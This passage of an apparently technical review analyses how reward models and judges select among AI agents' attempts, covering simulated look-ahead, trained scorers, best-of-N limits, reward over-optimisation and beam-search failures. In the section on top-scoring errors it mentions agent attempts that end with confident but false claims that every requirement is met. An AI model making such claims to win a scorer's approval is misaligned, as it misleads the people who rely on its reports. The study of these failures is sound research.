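The agent proposes an action, and the simulator predicts what the real system would return. For each prediction, the simulator can look up records in the real system up to six times, but it can't change anything. It can also run short programs, for instance to compute an exact total. The agent continues from the predicted result until the simulated attempt ends. After several attempts, the same language model scores them, and the system carries out only the best one for real.

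Each look-up can depend on the last, and Li, Inan and colleagues prove that this can save a great many look-ups. Suppose a customer's record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions that decides the outcome. Following the chain takes four look-ups. A simulator that has to choose all its look-ups in advance faces 1,000 possible endings. In general, with D steps and K possibilities at each, following the chain takes at most D + 1 look-ups. To keep the error rate at or below δ when the final record holds β bits of information, choosing in advance takes at least

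(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D

With δ = 0.1 and β = 10, that is 800 look-ups in this example. This is a worst case, and real systems are usually more predictable. Still, when the researchers made GPT-5.4 choose its look-ups in advance, success after 16 simulated attempts fell from 82.0 to 74.0 percent on airline tasks and from 77.2 to 68.4 percent on retail tasks.

Those tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in the real environment after choosing among different numbers of simulated attempts.

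| Simulated attempts | Airline, 50 tasks (%) | Retail, 114 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| 16 | 82.0 | 77.2 |

A random pick from 16 attempts would succeed about as often as the single attempt in the first row, so the gains of 22 and 28 points come from the choices made by GPT-5.4, which was not trained as a scorer. Over both kinds of task, success rose from 52.4 percent with one attempt to 78.7 percent with 16. Li, Inan and colleagues treat the results of attempts run in the real environment, 64.0 and 94.5 percent, as a ceiling. The simulation therefore lowers success by about 12 points before any choosing. The larger gap at 16 attempts may come from wrong predictions, wrong choices or both.

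The simulator, at least, did not need training for the target environments. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the general model, the untrained system reached 79.8 percent on retail tasks with 16 attempts. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained to predict environments reached 62.3 percent. The trained version had to work from a fixed description, while the untrained system could look things up, so the difference mainly shows how much looking things up helps.

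In a test of single steps with the Qwen model, 82.2 percent of the predictions were right on office tasks, but only 41.1 percent were right in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The method depends on read-only access to the relevant records. A customer-service system may provide that access, but on many websites an agent can see the effect of a click only after clicking.

### What a trained scorer still offers

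The cost of a judge depends on when the system uses it. In the desktop experiments of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, comparing ten finished attempts cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to make them, so a cheaper scorer would have saved almost nothing. Step-by-step search needs far more scoring. AgentRM's beam search scores 25 candidates at every step, or 250 over a ten-step attempt. A trained scorer reads each candidate once and returns a number. A judge that compares two candidates at a time needs at least 24 comparisons to find the best of 25, and twice as many if it has to see each pair in both orders. Judges also usually write out their reasons, which takes extra time and money.

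Biré and colleagues tested this trade-off for web agents. They replaced their small trained network with general vision-language models (a 7B model, a 72B model and a GPT model), which chose among the proposed actions. They conclude that the trained network offers the better balance of compute and success. The frozen model that reads the page for the network saves compute by writing no text. This advantage holds for websites the network was trained on, and collecting the thousands of training attempts takes additional compute.

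The other reason to train a scorer is accuracy in a familiar domain. A general model can misjudge what works with a particular set of tools. In a pilot analysis in *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's model ranked two possible next tools whose success rates in the same situation were known. It preferred the tool with the lower success rate in 49 percent of cases. This suggests that records of past use contain information that the model lacks, although ranking its own next step is not quite the same as judging two attempts.

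Their system, CITA, trains a scorer on such records and uses a general language model as one of its teachers. The training examples are pairs of possible next tool calls in the same situation, and they come from three sources:

- **Past attempts.** The value of each call is the share of recorded attempts that succeeded after it.
- **A simple simulation.** A program draws a random success probability for every tool and a reliability for every step from one tool to the next, based on the records. It values a sequence of calls by multiplying these numbers. Three tools at 0.9 with two steps at 0.95 give 0.66.
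- **A language model's comparisons.** The model imagines how the task would continue after each of the two calls and decides whether it would succeed. The value is the share of successes over several repetitions, and the program drops pairs on which the answers vary too much.

The scorer learns the value of each call and the difference between the two calls. It also estimates its own reliability for each call, and the agent takes the call with the highest product of value and reliability. For example, the agent would choose a call with a value of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 (product 0.54) over one with a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 (product 0.40).

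CITA completed 49.7 percent of tasks, averaged over three benchmarks and two 7B to 8B agents. It completed 43.9 percent without the language model's comparisons in the training data, and 38.6 percent without the simulated pairs. The general model's judgement was therefore useful as training material, but less useful than the simulated pairs, which drew on crude statistics about the tools. These figures also include the effect of reinforcement learning on the agent, and they depend on another language model, GPT-4o, to decide which attempts succeeded.

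CITA needs recorded attempts with the tools the agent will use, and Li, Zhang and colleagues leave the study of tools that change or appear later to future work. A strong general judge with access to the results is probably the better choice for a new set of tools and a handful of finished attempts, and a developer can use it immediately. Training a scorer makes more sense for an agent that will use the same tools thousands of times, especially if it has to choose at every step.

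## Does more search help when the scorer is unreliable?

An agent that makes more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. But it also produces more failures, and any scorer, trained or prompted, will give some of them high scores. These errors are more common in unfamiliar environments, which limits how much extra attempts can help.

### A limit that more attempts cannot raise

Consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects. A share p of the agent's attempts at a task succeed, and the scorer accepts successes at rate t and failures at rate f. Accepted successes then make up a share pt of all attempts, and accepted failures a share (1 − p)f. If the agent makes so many attempts that the scorer accepts at least one, and the system picks at random among those, the chosen attempt succeeds with probability

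pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, because further attempts add accepted successes and accepted failures in the same proportion.

Suppose 30 percent of attempts succeed. In a familiar environment, a scorer might accept 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, so the limit on the search's success rate is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 percent. In an unfamiliar environment, the scorer might accept 70 percent of successes and 40 percent of failures, so the limit is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.28), or 43 percent. If the scorer accepts both at the same rate, the limit is 30 percent, the same as a random pick. If it accepts failures at a higher rate than successes, the search does worse than a random pick.

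The table shows how quickly the success rate approaches these limits. If the scorer rejects every attempt, the system picks one at random. The misleading scorer accepts 40 percent of successes and 70 percent of failures.

| Attempts | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar (%) | Misleading (%) | Oracle selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 47 | 36 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 70 | 42 | 20 | 83 |
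| 10 | 78 | 43 | 20 | 97 |
| 100 | 79 | 43 | 20 | 100 |

Increasing the attempts from five to ten adds eight points in the familiar environment but only one in the unfamiliar one. With ten attempts, 97 percent of the sets of attempts contain a success, so the agent is no longer the main obstacle.

Accepting fewer failures usually helps more than accepting more successes. If the scorer in the unfamiliar environment accepted every success but still accepted 40 percent of failures, the limit would rise from 43 to 52 percent. If it instead accepted only 10 percent of failures, the limit would be 75 percent.

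The formula assumes a single task, independent attempts and fixed acceptance rates. But a model often repeats the same mistake across attempts, and a scorer that accepts the mistake once will probably accept it every time. Extra attempts may therefore add even less than the table suggests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for short programs. They ran the programs through each benchmark's standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of the passing programs were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Part of this follows from the formula, since a lower p gives a lower limit even if the tests are equally strict for every model. For several weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let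 them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. A correct program scored 1 point, an accepted but incorrect one lost a fixed number of points, and finding no acceptable program scored 0. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

Extra attempts become riskier because the agent solves the easy tasks early and spends later attempts on the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and attempts succeed 90 percent of the time on easy tasks and 5 percent on hard ones. The scorer accepts every success and 10 percent of failures. After one attempt per task, 10 percent of accepted answers are wrong. After many attempts, the scorer has also accepted an answer to nearly every hard task, and 33 percent of accepted answers are wrong. The share of tasks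 with a correct answer still rises from 48 to 67 percent, so the extra attempts are worthwhile if errors do little harm. A user who needs a bug-free program, or who is having the agent make a purchase that can't be undone, may prefer no answer to one that might be wrong.

### Errors among the highest scores

Reward models usually give graded scores, and best-of-N keeps only the attempt with the highest score. With many attempts, this is like raising the acceptance threshold until only one attempt passes. Whether that attempt is a success depends on how often successes and failures get extremely high scores. A scorer that is right about most attempts can still be wrong about the ones it scores highest.

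Suppose the scorer in the unfamiliar environment gives its top scores to 1 percent of successes and 3 percent of failures. Perhaps these failures end with a confident but false claim that every requirement is met, like the one that may have misled Scorer B in the sandals example. Below the top scores, successes still tend to score higher than failures, as before. With five attempts, the chosen one succeeds 40 percent of the time, because a set that small rarely includes a top score. With 100 attempts, at least one top score appears 91 percent of the time, and only one in eight top-scoring attempts is a success. The success rate falls to 15 percent, half that of a random pick.

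Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score of the chosen attempt keeps rising while its true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for answers to written instructions. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores because human ratings would have been too expensive. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers and picked the best of n new answers.

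The true score of the picks followed

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √( log n − (n − 1) ÷ n )

Here d measures how far the picks differ from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the scorer. As d increases, the true score rises to a peak at d = α ÷ (2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well.

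Because d grows slowly, a small change in the scorer can greatly change the best number of attempts. Five attempts give d = 0.9, and 60,000 give only 3.2. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at about 150 attempts. Doubling β moves it to about six. Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers and more training data gave better true scores, and that more data also reduced over-optimisation. An unfamiliar environment may act like a weaker scorer, but their experiments don't test this.

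They also considered a simple model in which each score is the true value plus random error. If both follow a bell curve, the share of any gain in score that is real is

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so more search would help less than the scores suggest but would never make the result worse. The measured decline must therefore come from a different pattern of errors, such as the excess of failures among the top scores in the example above.

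*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much training data a scorer needs to support more search. In its idealised model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and only a fraction of those are relevant to any new request. The expected gain from search cannot exceed the gain from picking the best of these relevant answers, however many candidates the search considers. If the answers' values follow a bell curve, this limit grows only with the square root of log M, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40 percent.

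Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula using up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. The fraction of relevant answers is a rough measure of transfer, and the formula suggests that training data from other environments lose some but not all of their value. However, the limit assumes the system makes the best possible use of the data. A scorer that ranks wrong answers above right ones in a new environment can do much worse. The experiments also used single answers to requests, not records of agents at work.

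### What happened when agents made more attempts

Xia and colleagues tested larger N on PDDL, the planning puzzles that were new to AgentRM. They compared their explicit scorer, their implicit scorer and the LLM judge with oracle selection.

The explicit scorer's picks kept improving as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that its highest scores were still informative in an unfamiliar environment. But with five attempts, its picks had scored below a single greedy attempt, so some of the extra attempts only made up for that loss.

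The implicit scorer's picks got worse once N, the number of candidate attempts, became large enough. Xia and colleagues suggest that the number of candidates may have confused the scorer. That seems unlikely, since it scores each attempt separately. Over-optimisation is a better explanation. Adding attempts to a set cannot make its best attempt worse, so if the picks decline, poor attempts with high scores must be displacing better ones.

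The judge gained little, so it too fell further behind oracle selection. The number of candidates matters here because the judge's input limit cut off more of the text as N grew. Comparing attempts two at a time would avoid part of this problem. In the customer-service experiments of Li, Inan and colleagues, a much stronger judge, GPT-5.4, was still producing gains at 16 simulated attempts.

With only 60 puzzles, small differences between the curves mean little. The test also doesn't show where the explicit scorer's gains would stop.

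Xi and colleagues tried up to 64 attempts per task in WebShop, where they had also trained their scorer, AgentPRM. The attempts it picked succeeded on 64.5 percent of tasks with eight attempts, 69.0 percent with 16, 71.0 percent with 32 and 74.0 percent with 64. Across their three environments, results with the two simpler scorers tended to level off or decline as the number of attempts grew, which Xi and colleagues suggest may be due to false positives. They had trained all three scorers on the environments they tested them in, so too much search can evidently be a problem even without a change of environment.

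### Why early mistakes matter more in beam search

A wrong score affects only the final choice in best-of-N, but in beam search it can remove the only good branch early in the search, as with the 17-dollar sandals.

These risks add up over a long task. Suppose only one branch leads to success and the scorer has a 95 percent chance of keeping it at each step. The chance that the branch remains after ten steps is about 60 percent. It would be about 35 percent if the per-step chance were 90 percent, and about 90 percent if the per-step chance were 99 percent. The agent is more likely to succeed when several branches can lead to success or when it can recover from a mistake, for example by returning to the search page.

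A wider beam keeps more branches, but they may soon become similar. Suppose the search keeps five states and tries five actions from each, and the scorer overrates one of the states. If it also overrates the five states that follow from that state, they can fill the whole beam at the next step. Scoring more candidates per step also makes it more likely that the scorer will overrate at least one.

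Xi and colleagues' beam search results include a clear failure of this kind. The table shows WebShop success rates for their smallest policy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at three beam sizes.

| Scorer | 2×2 (%) | 4×4 (%) | 8×8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Step-value scorer | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |

A version of this model trained on expert examples succeeded 30.5 percent of the time with a single greedy attempt. Search guided by the outcome scorer did worse than that at every width, and worst at the widest. The fall from 19.5 to 8.0 percent is a little over twice its standard error, assuming 100 independent tasks. With the other two scorers, wider searches raised success rates a great deal, so the policy model is unlikely to be the cause.

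A likely reason is that the outcome scorer was trained only on finished attempts, while beam search uses it to score unfinished ones. Even in a familiar shop, a half-finished purchase is an unfamiliar input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because results with the same kind of scorer rose from 73.8 to 78.8 in BabyAI as the beam widened. With the larger 3B policy model, the outcome scorer's WebShop results peaked at the middle width and then fell by two points, which could easily be chance.

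Step-by-step search can also prevent mistakes that best-of-N can only reject after an attempt is finished. In a planning puzzle, dropping a bad move at once leaves the remaining steps for better ones. This may be why AgentRM's beam search did better than its best-of-5 on PDDL. So beam search isn't always the worse choice when the scorer is unreliable. It depends on whether the scorer gives bad moves low scores before the search discards the good ones.

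### Abstaining and conservative scores

One remedy is to act on a score only when the scorer is confident. Gill and colleagues tested this with a version of Precog-RM trained on attempts cut off at random points. While an agent works, the scorer repeatedly estimates the agent's chance of success. With a threshold of 0.9, the system stops the attempt and records a success if the estimate exceeds 0.9, or a failure if it drops below 0.1. Otherwise the scorer abstains and the attempt continues.

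The table shows the results for customer service (Tau2-Bench) and function calling (BFCL).

| Benchmark | Threshold | Attempts stopped early (%) | Correct among those (%) | Steps saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.9 | 45 | 84 | 20 |
| BFCL | 0.9 | 37 | 90 | 16 |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.8 | 69 | 74 | roughly 40 |
| BFCL | 0.8 | 56 | 77 | roughly 30 |

The lower threshold saves much more computation but also adds many errors. For every 100 attempts, it adds about 13 correct decisions and 11 wrong ones in customer service, and about ten correct and nine wrong in function calling. The scorer is also overconfident in three of the four rows, since predictions made with at least 80 percent confidence should be right at least 80 percent of the time.

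Medical interviews were much harder to predict. Accuracy was close to chance at every threshold, and at 0.8 the system stopped only 25 percent of attempts. Gill and colleagues call this correct abstention. Abstaining did limit the errors, but the scorer was still confident without good reason in a quarter of the interviews. Each version of the scorer had also trained on the benchmark used to test it, so these results don't show whether its confidence would drop in an unfamiliar field, where abstaining matters most.

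The threshold also affected the agents that Gill and colleagues trained with early stopping. The setting that saved nearly half the computation used a threshold of 0.8. Lowering it to 0.7 saved 63.0 percent of the computation but reduced the success rate to 28.3 percent, so the agent kept only about half of the improvement from normal training. A more cautious setting, which let four of every 16 attempts run to the end regardless of their scores, saved 10.1 percent of the computation and reached a success rate of 35.6 percent, about the same as normal training.

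The same idea could work for best-of-N. If no candidate scores above the threshold, the system could return the agent's single greedy attempt or ask the user. On PDDL, where every best-of-5 result was below greedy search, this fallback might have avoided the loss. Gill and colleagues used their threshold only to stop attempts, so how well it would work for choosing among finished ones has yet to be tested.

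Another remedy is to lower scores that may be too high. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of scorers and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. Suppose three scorers give a sound attempt 0.80, 0.75 and 0.78, and a flawed one 0.98, 0.40 and 0.45. The first scorer alone would choose the flawed attempt. If the system instead uses each attempt's lowest score, it compares 0.75 with 0.40 and chooses the sound one. In Qiao and colleagues' reasoning tests, giving more weight to low predictions added about a point or less to best-of-16 accuracy.

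Such corrections work only when the scorers give the flawed attempt different scores. Scorers trained on the same shopping, household and laboratory tasks may all overrate the same bad move in a planning puzzle, and then even the lowest score is too high.
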